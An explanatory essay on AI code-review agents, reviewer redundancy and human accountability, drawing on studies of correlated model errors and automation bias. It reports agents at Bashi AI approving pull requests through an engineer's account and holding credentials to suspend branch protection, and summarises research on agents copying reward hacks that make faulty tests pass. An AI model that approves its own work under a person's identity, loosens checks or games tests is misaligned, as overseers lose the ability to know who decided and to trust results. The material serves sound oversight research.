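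Labels on a human account are easier to miss, because someone reading a reply from a colleague's account has to notice the line saying that Claude wrote it. Optional credit lines, which developers call trailers, are even weaker evidence, because a missing trailer may only mean that somebody turned the setting off. Microsoft's code editor VS Code has a setting that credits Copilot as co-author. It was off by default until version 1.117 changed the default in April, according to dmitrivMS in *VS Code changes default for Copilot co-author attribution in commit messages*. The number of Copilot trailers could therefore rise after that release even if developers used Copilot no more than before.

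At Bashi AI, some agent sessions added trailers and others didn't. Manji examined 342 unmarked pull requests from the lead's account that had merged since the surviving transcripts began. Agents had opened 330 of them, so a missing marker didn't show that a person had done the work.

Farrag and Saber found no standard trailer for agent authorship in the Git or GitHub documentation they collected, so an investigator has to learn how each tool records it. GitHub's organisation audit log has a field that marks an actor as an AI agent, but it would presumably help little when the agent uses a person's login. The log keeps review events for only 180 days, and its listed fields don't distinguish an approval from a comment. Manji could count approvals because the pull request itself records the difference.

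### Separating agents' actions from people's decisions

The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own account, so that the records at least show when an approval came from an agent. Copilot's cloud agent already has its own account. Manji also cites an open-source project that moved its agent to a separate identity in October 2026 after finding the same problem.

A separate account isn't enough, because any GitHub account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Even a correctly labeled agent could supply the one approval that a repository requires. Manji therefore proposes listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval for every merge. Agents could still review and comment, but their approvals wouldn't meet the requirement. Bashi AI had not tried this when the study ended.

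Agents submitted approvals through Manji's account for 86 of the engineers' pull requests in under three weeks, or about six each working day. At that rate, Manji could have opened and approved each one personally. A company with thousands of changes a day could do this only for changes to its riskier files, and could let agents approve the rest under their own names.

Agents also need to be prevented from changing branch protection. Bashi AI stopped suspending its approval and testing rules from 3 October, and the rules stayed in force on the main branch, but the agents still had credentials that could have suspended them. Letting only people change those settings would remove this risk, and a log of who changed them and why would let an auditor see past exceptions. Manji proposes both measures but had not tested either.

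GitHub has another safeguard, a setting that requires approval from someone other than the last person to push an edit. It could stop an agent from updating a branch and then approving the new version through the same account. Bashi AI had the setting switched off. Manji doesn't know whether it would have blocked any of the 71 merges, because that depends on how GitHub treats an edit that only brings a branch up to date.

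The hardest fact to record is who decided. A team could ask its agents to name in every approval the person who authorised it, and Manji suggests adding a session identifier to each review, but an agent's statement could be false or mistaken. The record is independent evidence only if it comes through a channel that the agent can't use. The simplest is an ordinary approval from an account whose credentials the person never shares with an agent. This would show that the person accepted the change, though not how much of it they had read.

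Most of Manji's checklist remains a proposal. Only one of its eight measures was fully in place during the study. After the false passes on 1 October, the merge script began reading the exact required test. Manji had also checked past merges and surveyed the engineers once each, but recommends doing both regularly. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using the lead's account. The company planned to separate the agents' identities before the audit and to tell its auditor about the approvals the agents had submitted.

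The shop could adopt the same measures. It should also record who enabled agent approval for the whole repository, when and why, and store that record where it will outlast the platform's log.

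## How much protection a second check adds

Suppose the shop gives its agents their own accounts and now requires both an agent and an engineer to approve every payment change. Its records will show two checks on each change. How much safer this makes customers depends on how often the engineer catches a fault the agent missed.

### The arithmetic of two checks

If the reviewing agent misses a defect with probability a, and the engineer who looks next misses it with probability h', the defect gets past both with probability a × h'. Here h' covers only the defects that the agent missed, so it may differ from h, the share of all defects that the engineer would miss working alone.

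The two are equal if the checks are independent, meaning the engineer is equally likely to miss a defect whether or not the agent missed it. If the engineer alone misses 40 per cent of defects and the agent misses 30 per cent, independent checks would together miss 12 per cent (0.30 × 0.40). The table uses illustrative numbers to show what happens as h' rises, for an engineer who would miss 40 per cent alone.

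| Agent's miss rate (a) | Engineer's miss rate after the agent has missed (h') | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 (independent) | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 (independent) | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the engineer would have done better without the agent. This happens whenever a × h' > h, or h' > h/a. With an agent that misses 70 per cent of defects, the threshold for h' is 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. With one that misses 30 per cent, it is 1.33, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. So an agent that misses fewer defects than the engineer would alone can't make the pair worse than the engineer, however little the engineer does.

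There are two main reasons why h' might be higher than h. The agent and the engineer may find the same defects hard to see, or the engineer may look less carefully because the agent has already looked. Shared blind spots alone can make the agent useless but not harmful. An engineer who works as hard as before still catches 60 per cent of all defects, so the pair can't miss more than 40 per cent. The pair can miss 42 per cent only if the engineer puts in less effort.

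The formula is slightly optimistic because it assumes that somebody acts on every defect either checker finds. It also leaves out false alarms, which waste time and sometimes lead an author to change code that already worked.

### Shared blind spots

The double charge got past two agents, and the same formula applies to them, with h' as the second agent's miss rate on whatever the first has missed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the joint miss rate into two parts. If two checkers wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept it with probability

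p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part is what two independent checkers would both miss, and the second is what they also both miss because their errors are correlated. With miss rates of 0.30 and 0.40, a correlation of 0.26 raises the total from 0.12 to about 0.18. The table shows about the same increase when the engineer becomes less careful and their miss rate rises to 0.60.

A common remedy is to buy the second agent from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 models from five families judge the same true and false claims. They took the verdicts partly from the models' answers and partly from probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models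 accepted was only slightly lower (8.9 against 9.8 per cent). With another type, the correlation was also lower for different families, but the share was slightly higher. Across individual pairs, the share accepted by both ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a team that chose its second agent only by family would ignore most of what matters, including the agent's accuracy.

These models were judging short factual claims, not reviewing each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more closely correlated when one model reviews another's work.

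Shared errors are also hard to notice, since two agents that make the same mistake agree. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking both models about each claim and its opposite. The shop could ask its agents whether a retry can charge a customer twice and, separately, whether it can't. If both agents said yes to both questions, the shop would know they shared an error without knowing the right answer. The method fails when both are consistently wrong.

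Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or an architecture, and when they were more accurate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. This doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, which is what a team needs to know about its reviewers. But Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. The Claude Code team's parallel reviewers are all Claude, so they probably add less protection than the same number of independent reviewers would.

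Panickssery and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that models acting as judges also tend to prefer their own output. An agent might therefore be too lenient when it reviews code from its own model, although it could prefer that code and still catch the bugs in it.

### Same-model and different-model code review

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit either the original program or a corrected one, which the researchers ran against hidden tests.

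| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6%, 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6%, 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4%, 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4%, 82.8% |

Codex repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failures on a second look, so a reviewer can be useful even when it is the same model as the writer. Claude repaired more of Codex's failures, but it was also the better programmer. On Claude's own ten failures, the two reviewers did equally well. Ten failures are too few to be conclusive, but the results fit the simple explanation that a reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model from the writer.

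The two-check formula doesn't account for drafts that the reviewer breaks. Codex made Claude's work worse overall, mainly by replacing programs that already passed. Xiang and colleagues point out that their instructions always made the reviewer submit a program, which may have encouraged rewriting. A reviewing agent that only comments would do less direct damage, though the agent that wrote the code might still act on a bad comment.

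Song used planted errors instead. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, with five errors inserted into each. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together, the two models found 85, or 56.7 per cent. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64, or 42.7 per cent.

The mixed pair did better, but its two models did not miss errors independently. Sixty-five errors got past both models, compared with about 54 expected from independent reviewers with the same miss rates. GPT-5.4 missed 57 per cent of all the errors (h in the terms used above) and 69 per cent of those that Claude had missed (h').

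Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than simply a different model. On the code alone, a Claude reviewer scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. Song also used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and didn't check the matches by hand. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the overlap is consistent with the other studies.

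A second model is worth having if it is at least as capable as the first, because it will sometimes catch what the first one missed. Other companies' models, for example, caught the double-counted refund that Claude's review had passed. But different models can make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading evidence. The shop's simulated processor always replied, so a passing test would have reassured any reviewer that took it at face value. A more realistic test might have protected customers better than a third agent.

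### Cheating that spreads between agents

The formula treats each change separately, but agents often read earlier work in the same repository. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how one bad submission can lead to more. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a model. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told them not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

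When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in the file, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, a reviewing agent caught nearly every cheat but didn't fully prevent further cheating. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent in line could still see each cheat, almost always labeled "rejected", and cheated too in 59 of the 172 cases.

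Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be true. An "accepted" label may act as permission, since agents copied the same cheat much more often with that label than without it. The cheat also gave agents a way to pass a test that honest code kept failing, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats.

Copying was much harder to stop after a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent warned its teammates in a chat, 20 per cent of them copied an unlabelled cheat and 82 per cent copied an accepted one. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent.

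So a reviewer's miss can lead to more than one bad change, because the merged code becomes an example for later agents. More defects might then reach reviewers, even if their miss rates stay the same. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Starting a new session for each task may also help. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

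Most of these sessions used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agent at the shop made an honest mistake and broke no rule, and Vaid didn't test whether such mistakes spread the way cheats do.

### People who share a check do less of it

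People can also weaken a second check by putting less effort into it. Psychologists use the term social loafing for when someone makes less effort on a task in a group than they would alone. It is one way to measure diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others share the same duty. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, notes that people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others join in. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the same effect in mental work. In a 1989 study, people in groups of three thought of only 75 per cent as many uses for an object as they did alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

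People are more likely to loaf when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is already doing well, or when their contributions duplicate a partner's. An engineer who approves changes after a reliable agent has reviewed them is in at least the last two situations.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* tested this in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) gave 36 people several simultaneous jobs, including checking an automated system's diagnoses against the raw readings. Half believed they alone were responsible for the checking. The others believed the person at the next workstation was checking the same system, and that only the pair's combined result would count. Each person could check 144 diagnoses over about 48 minutes.

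People working alone fully checked 112 of the diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Over time, those working alone checked slightly more and those with partners slightly less. Each pair together covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone, although a study this small could easily miss a modest difference. If two people had each checked as often as those working alone, and independently, they would have covered about 137. The second person therefore added about 13 checked diagnoses instead of 25.

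The automated system never failed in that study, so the study measured how much people checked, not how many faults they found. Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. Each person with a partner found 25 per cent fewer of them than a person working alone, and the pair together again did no better than one person. This difference between partnered and solo workers disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance (discussed in the next section).

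Skitka's team, working with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, had earlier compared crews with individuals. They put 48 students working alone and 48 working in pairs through a flight simulation with an automated aid that announced events requiring a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always right.

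Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31 per cent, and crews did no better than individuals. If two people checked independently, both should miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, which is 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews, a difference that large should have been easy to see. Participants also followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a second person made no difference. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the typical errors in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, but not the number of events they missed.

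Social loafing may not be the only reason the crews did so poorly. Skitka's team didn't measure how closely each person watched, and the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. A human reviewer with their own work to do is in much the same position.

### Why adding checkers can lower safety

Engineers often add spare parts to make a machine safer. If a part and its spare each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, both will fail one time in a hundred. In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Scott Sagan argued that this reasoning can go wrong when the parts are people who know about each other. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey explain that Sagan calculated what would happen if each extra person made everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. Crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but adding more people would make the crew less reliable, until it did worse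 than one person alone.

For example, suppose one guard notices 90 per cent of intruders, and each additional guard lowers every guard's rate by 15 percentage points. Together, two guards would notice about 94 per cent of intruders, four would notice 91 per cent, and five only 83 per cent.

If a team requires three human approvals on every change, each reviewer could relax because the others are also checking. By contrast, an agent with no access to the other agents' findings runs the same way however many there are. But each additional agent may give the engineer who reviews last another reason to relax.

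### When a machine has already checked

In code review, the agent usually leaves its findings first and a person looks afterwards. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch studied this arrangement in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023). They had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half of the students worked alone. The others received images that a robot arm appeared to have inspected first, with its findings marked in red. It marked 91 of the 96 defects correctly. The five it missed all came in the last quarter of the session, after about an hour without mistakes.

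People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. The miss rates were therefore about 15 per cent and 34 per cent, which are measured values for h and h'.

The two groups appeared to work equally hard. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each person looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each image, took the same time and said they had put in a lot of effort. The people who checked after the robot seem to have looked at the defects without taking them in. A team that tried to detect careless approvals by recording how long engineers spent on each diff could miss this.

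Cymek's 2024 experiments are more encouraging. Participants searched pictures for a hidden letter, in a setup that imitated the double reading of breast scans, where two radiologists examine the same images. In one experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made, and they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. Even so, in the final part, where the second inspectors saw no marks, pairs found 6.1 of the nine targets and people working alone found 3.2.

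In another experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had found, and nobody searched less carefully. People working alone found 3.6 of nine targets per block. Pairs found 6.4, slightly more than expected from two independent searchers. The shop could copy this by having an engineer read a payment change before opening the agent's findings. The engineer would spend some time on faults the agent had already caught, which is reasonable for payment code but too much for every change.

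First inspectors didn't reduce their effort in either experiment, and may have worked a little harder when they knew a partner would see their marks. This is encouraging for author ownership because it suggests that engineers won't necessarily become careless when they know someone will review their changes.

In an earlier study that Cymek reviews, people checked a document for errors, which is closer to code review. When a very reliable person had checked it first, the second reader spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first reader was less reliable. People seem to adjust their effort to the quality of the earlier check, so an engineer may trust a good reviewing agent more with every month without an incident.

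### What carries over to code review

The laboratory sessions lasted an hour or two, and most of the participants were students with nothing at stake. A professional who might have to explain a double charge has more reason to be careful. But engineers work with the same agent for months, so they have much longer to get used to relying on it. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

The tasks also differ in how easy the faults are to see. Anyone who looks properly at a cracked capacitor can see the crack, but an engineer can study a moved line of code for several minutes without realising what it does. For subtle faults like this, h may already be 0.80 or more for someone working alone. Slackening then matters less, because the person was unlikely to find the fault even with full effort.

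An agent can also do much more than the aids in these experiments, which only marked a spot or announced an event. It can trace a payment through several files, run the code and explain possible problems. A good explanation could make h' lower than h by pointing the engineer to a risky part of the change where the agent had missed the actual fault, but an agent that reports nothing gives no such help.

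But the researchers had scripted the aids to miss very little. The robot missed about 5 per cent of defects and the flight aid failed to announce 6 per cent of events, while each of Song's reviewers missed more than half of the planted errors. Newer agents may do much better, but a team can't assume that its agent is as reliable as the robot.

The Claude Code team already tests its reviewing agent on past incidents, which gives an estimate of a. To estimate h', a team could take the changes that caused the incidents the agent missed, mix them in with ordinary changes, and count how many the engineers catch. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, because people who rarely find a target often overlook it when it appears. The fakes keep targets from becoming too rare.

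This applies to engineers as well. When an agent removes more defects, the engineer has fewer left to find and may find it harder to stay alert for them. A better agent can therefore raise h' even if the engineer tries just as hard.

### A strong agent with an inattentive person

A reviewing agent is still worth having if it catches far more defects than the engineer's reduced attention lets through. If the agent misses only 5 per cent of defects, and the engineer becomes so inattentive that they miss 90 per cent of those, the pair misses 4.5 per cent. The engineer alone would have missed 40 per cent.

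The circuit-board results show the same thing. The robot missed five of the 96 defects, and people working after it missed an average of 1.7 of those five. If they accepted all of the robot's correct marks, a person and the robot together missed fewer than 2 defects on average, compared with about 19 for a person working alone.

The gain is smaller when people ignore some of what the machine finds or follow it when it is wrong. In another of Skitka's studies, students with an automated aid missed, on average, 2.4 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.2 of the same events. Those with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events against 84, but the formula would predict a much larger gain from an aid that announced 94 per cent of events.

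The same arithmetic supports Monperrus's case against routine human review. If the agent misses 5 per cent of defects and the engineer catches a tenth of those, the engineer stops one defect in every 200. Suppose the shop merges 1,000 changes a month and one in 20 contains a defect. Its engineers would have to review 4,000 changes over four months to catch one extra defect. At five minutes per change, that would take more than 330 hours.

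The engineers' time would be better spent on payment code. If 40 changes a month touched payments, spending an hour on each would take 40 hours, about half the time it would take to quickly approve every change.

Growth in output can also cancel the gain, as with the Claude Code team's reverts. A team might replace an engineer who missed 40 per cent of defects with a pair that missed 4.5 per cent. If its output also grew twelvefold, like that of Anthropic's main repository, and each change was as likely to contain a defect as before, about a third more defects would get through each day.

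## Whether being held to account makes people check more carefully

An engineer who reviews a change after a reliable agent has reviewed it may catch few of the faults the agent missed. Author ownership and reviewer sign-off both attach a person's name to the change, partly in the hope that someone who may have to explain a failure will check more carefully beforehand. The name is useful after a failure because the shop then knows whom to ask. But it protects customers only if expecting to be asked changes what the engineer does before the merge. Most of the early experiments on this question come from aviation research in the 1990s.

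### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka divides the mistakes that come from automation bias into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or even when that information contradicts it.

If an engineer had approved the code that caused the double charge because the reviewing agent found no fault, that would have been an error of omission. Suppose instead that the retry code had been correct, and the reviewing agent had recommended moving the reference inside the loop so that each attempt could be traced separately. An author who accepted this advice without checking how the processor uses the reference would have made an error of commission. Approvers who rely on an agent's silence are more likely to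 make errors of omission, while authors working through an agent's comments are more likely to make errors of commission.

Skitka compared students who had an automated aid with students who did not. Those with the aid missed events and followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Students who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. The checking may have come before these opinions, because someone who checks carefully will catch more of the aid's mistakes and come away with a lower opinion of it. To find out whether a sense of responsibility makes people careful, researchers have to assign responsibility to some people and not to others.

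### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, using two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Participants who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show the bias.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in a further study published in 2000, made some people responsible, before they began, for the quality of their decisions. The paper says that those people checked the aid's recommendations more, and that people responsible for their overall performance made significantly better decisions than people with no such responsibility.

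Whether accountability makes people check more carefully probably depends a great deal on what they are accountable for. Missing an event lowers both accuracy and overall performance, so a person who expects questions about either has a reason to check. An engineer whose manager counts merges is also accountable, but careful checking reduces the number of merges.

Having to answer for a result is also different from being told to check it. In Skitka's crew study, telling people to verify had no effect, but nobody was going to ask them afterwards whether they had. In Cymek's 2018 experiment, people with a partner did as well as people working alone once they expected feedback on their own performance.

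Accountability may help most when an automated aid is less reliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students used an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable to identify targets. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

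In a similar experiment with pilots, however, the accountability that the researchers imposed had no significant effect on performance. The pilots flew simulated glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials, and the flights gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. When the researchers then looked for other differences among the pilots, they found that those who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, were significantly more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

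This second result is a correlation, because the researchers didn't decide which pilots would feel accountable. A conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and double-check the automation, without either causing the other. A pilot who had just checked everything might also find it easier to say they felt accountable. The researchers also made this comparison after the planned one had failed, which raises the risk that the pattern was produced by chance.

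The planned comparison is the better guide to what a new rule would do, because a rule would also impose accountability from outside. The experiment detected no effect in that comparison, but there may still have been one. Pilots may also have less room to improve than students, since they are used to answering for a flight and are on board when it goes wrong. Software engineers fall between the two groups. They have professional reputations to protect, but few risk much by approving one more small change.

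When the pilots described their decisions, they were also likely to remember cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. This is a problem for anyone who plans to ask questions after a failure. Three weeks after approving the payment change, an engineer could similarly report, in all sincerity, having seen a test for a lost reply when there was no such test.

### Warning about errors and telling people they are responsible

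Kupfer and colleagues compared two messages that a firm might show people who check an AI system's work. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings but didn't meet an essential requirement, and one had a low rating because the dashboard hadn't recognised an academic title. Participants could see the errors only if they opened the applicants' details.

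*Check the box!* compared three groups. The control group received basic instructions. The second group also learned how the dashboard worked, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The third group read about the EU's data protection law and an obligation to verify the ratings. Its instructions included the sentence "You are responsible for the selection decision," and the group expected to answer questions about its reasoning afterwards.

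Kupfer and colleagues measured checking by the time people spent, their clicks and the pages they opened. People who had read about errors checked more than the control group and thought they had made better decisions. People who had read about their responsibility showed neither difference, which surprised the researchers. Across the experiment, those who checked more also tended to pick more suitable applicants.

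The participants had little at stake, and the warning both explained the dashboard and gave them a reason to distrust it. Still, the result fits Skitka's finding that explaining an aid's typical errors did more than ordering people to verify. People told only that they are responsible still don't know where the system is likely to be wrong.

For a code platform, this suggests changing the message beside the approval button. "You are responsible for this change" would probably do little, but "This agent often misses faults that appear only when another service fails to reply" would give an engineer at the shop a specific kind of fault to look for. The team could base such a warning on the agent's results on past incidents.

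The display around the button might matter too. In the personnel experiment, half of the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single score spent less time on the screen that showed it. Cummings warns more generally, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, that a decision aid can weaken its user's sense of responsibility and so erode accountability. An agent's one-line verdict that a change is ready to approve could reduce both the time an engineer spends on that screen and the engineer's sense of responsibility. A list of what the agent examined and what it couldn't test would at least show the engineer what still needed checking.

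### Accountability can redirect effort

In the cockpit experiments, the researcher was present and had some authority over the participants. In a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) tested whether accountability would work without an authority figure present. Forty people played a 16-minute game in which they ran one hospital and a computer agent ran another. They could treat patients themselves or lend the agent doctors, nurses and surgeons.

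Half of the players read that they would have to justify their strategies to an expert in an interview afterwards. The others heard that a broken hard drive kept the computer from recording any data.

| Average result | Expected an interview | Thought nothing was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients the player treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients the agent treated | 58.0 | 53.2 |
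| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the total was not. Players who expected an interview were more generous to the agent, and their own hospitals treated fewer patients. They also felt slightly less prepared to justify their decisions, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

The game had no planted errors, so it measured cooperation rather than checking. The groups also differed in whether they thought the computer was recording them, which might have affected their play even without an interview. But the game illustrates a risk for sign-off rules. People who expect questions may put more effort into whatever they think the questions will be about without improving the overall result. For example, a reviewer who expects a manager to look at the number of comments can leave more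 comments.

Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most experiments are short. An approver might take a new rule seriously for a week and then give it little thought.

### Lerner and Tetlock's conditions at the merge

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on how accountability affects thinking. They concluded that it improves judgement when people know before making a decision that they will have to justify how they reached it, and don't know which answer the questioner would prefer. Most of the evidence came from people answering to other people, without an automated aid, but these conditions help to explain why having to give an ordinary approval might do so little to make people check more carefully.

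People need to know before they act that they will be questioned, because those who find out afterward tend to defend what they did. Approvers at the shop know generally that someone may ask about a change, but in practice nobody asks unless it fails, and by then the engineer who approved it has a strong motive to justify the approval. The administrator who enabled agent approval is even less likely to have expected questions, since that decision didn't concern any particular change. A team could meet this condition by telling both of them beforehand what they will have to explain, and to whom.

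Asking engineers only about outcomes is a poor way to encourage careful review, because most changes are harmless. Suppose one change in 20 contains a defect and the reviewing agent misses 5 per cent of those. One change in 400 then reaches the engineer with a defect that the agent missed. An engineer who approved 20 changes a day without opening any of them would let one through about once a month, on average, and it might be much longer before anybody noticed. With each uneventful day, the engineer would have more reason to think that reading the changes was a waste of time.

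Asking an engineer about their process can expose this habit even when nothing has gone wrong. Such questions might include which failure worried them most, what the tests left out, or what would have led them to refuse the change. Asking about process is also fairer to a careful engineer who missed a subtle fault, because they can describe a reasonable check that didn't find it.

The third condition is harder to meet at work. Tetlock found that people who know what their audience wants tend to choose the decision that is easiest to defend to that audience. If a manager plainly wants changes merged quickly, the safest answer is that the agent found no fault and the tests passed. That answer may satisfy the manager even if the engineer hasn't thought about the change at all. If the questioner is a security specialist, the engineer may look closely for security flaws and overlook a retry loop.

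Wilkins notes that people outside the laboratory usually know their audience. A team can still make its preferences harder to guess by having different colleagues ask the questions, all of whom gain nothing from a faster merge. It can ask about refusals and delays as well as approvals, so that neither approving a change nor holding it back is automatically the safe choice.

### Answering to a colleague and answering to a model

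An engineer may also write more careful code because a colleague will read it. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) studied this feeling of being accountable to a colleague, and what happened to it when a language model reviewed the code instead.

The researchers first interviewed 16 software engineers, who gave four personal reasons for feeling accountable for the quality of their code: their own standards, professional integrity, pride in the work and their reputation. One engineer felt bad when others thought the work was below standard. Another cared more about professional image than salary, expecting that a good image would eventually lead to a higher salary.

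The researchers then ran four focus groups in February 2024, with 23 people in all. In the first hour of each, participants acted out a code review in assigned roles, such as junior developers reviewing a senior colleague's work. In the second hour, they discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of the 23 had written and submitted.

When people reviewed each other's code, they began to describe its quality as a shared duty. A reviewer who approved a change felt "on the line" along with its author. Participants toned down their pride so they could accept criticism, but they still wanted to impress their colleagues, for example by finding something others had missed.

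ChatGPT's reviews did not produce this sense of shared duty. Several participants praised their quality, and one was pleased with security advice on a point they might not have considered. But participants couldn't hold the model accountable and didn't feel accountable to it. One said there was "no reputation in the game", and another would probably ignore its suggestions unless they concerned a very big issue.

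The paid participants in this simulated review described how they felt. Alami and colleagues didn't measure whether anybody wrote better code or found more faults. ChatGPT also saw only the submitted code, not the rest of the codebase, so some participants distrusted it. Current agents can read the whole repository. Improvements like this might make engineers trust the review more, but wouldn't give them a colleague whose good opinion they wanted to keep.

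Losing shared accountability may not always be bad. One participant said that with a model as reviewer, "I'll be the only person responsible". Experiments on shared checking suggest that someone in this position might work harder than someone with a human partner. But an engineer who expects no colleague to read the change has less to fear from submitting careless work. The focus groups can't show which effect is larger, and the answer may depend on whether an engineer cares more about their own standards or their reputation.

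In the double-charge case, a second agent reviewed the change, so no colleague was going to see the engineer's work unless it failed. The engineer may also have taken less pride in the code because an agent wrote it. Author ownership would have put the engineer's name on the change, but most of the usual social reasons to be careful were missing. A team that removes human review from most changes could restore some of those reasons by having colleagues occasionally discuss a merged change with its owner.

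### What would make a sign-off change behaviour

An engineer who has forty changes a day to approve doesn't have enough time to check them carefully. Expecting to be questioned later doesn't give the engineer more time, and may just lead them to prepare better excuses. If the shop wants an hour spent checking each payment change, it has to cut the engineer's other duties to make room and accept that some changes will wait.

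The shop also needs to tell approvers in advance that somebody will examine a random sample of their approvals, including changes that have caused no trouble. This needn't take long. Suppose four engineers each approve ten payment changes a month, and a colleague picks four of the 40 approvals at random and spends a quarter of an hour discussing each with the engineer who approved it. The colleague spends an hour a month on this, and the engineers spend an hour between them. Each engineer has about a 70 per cent chance of having at least one discussion that month.

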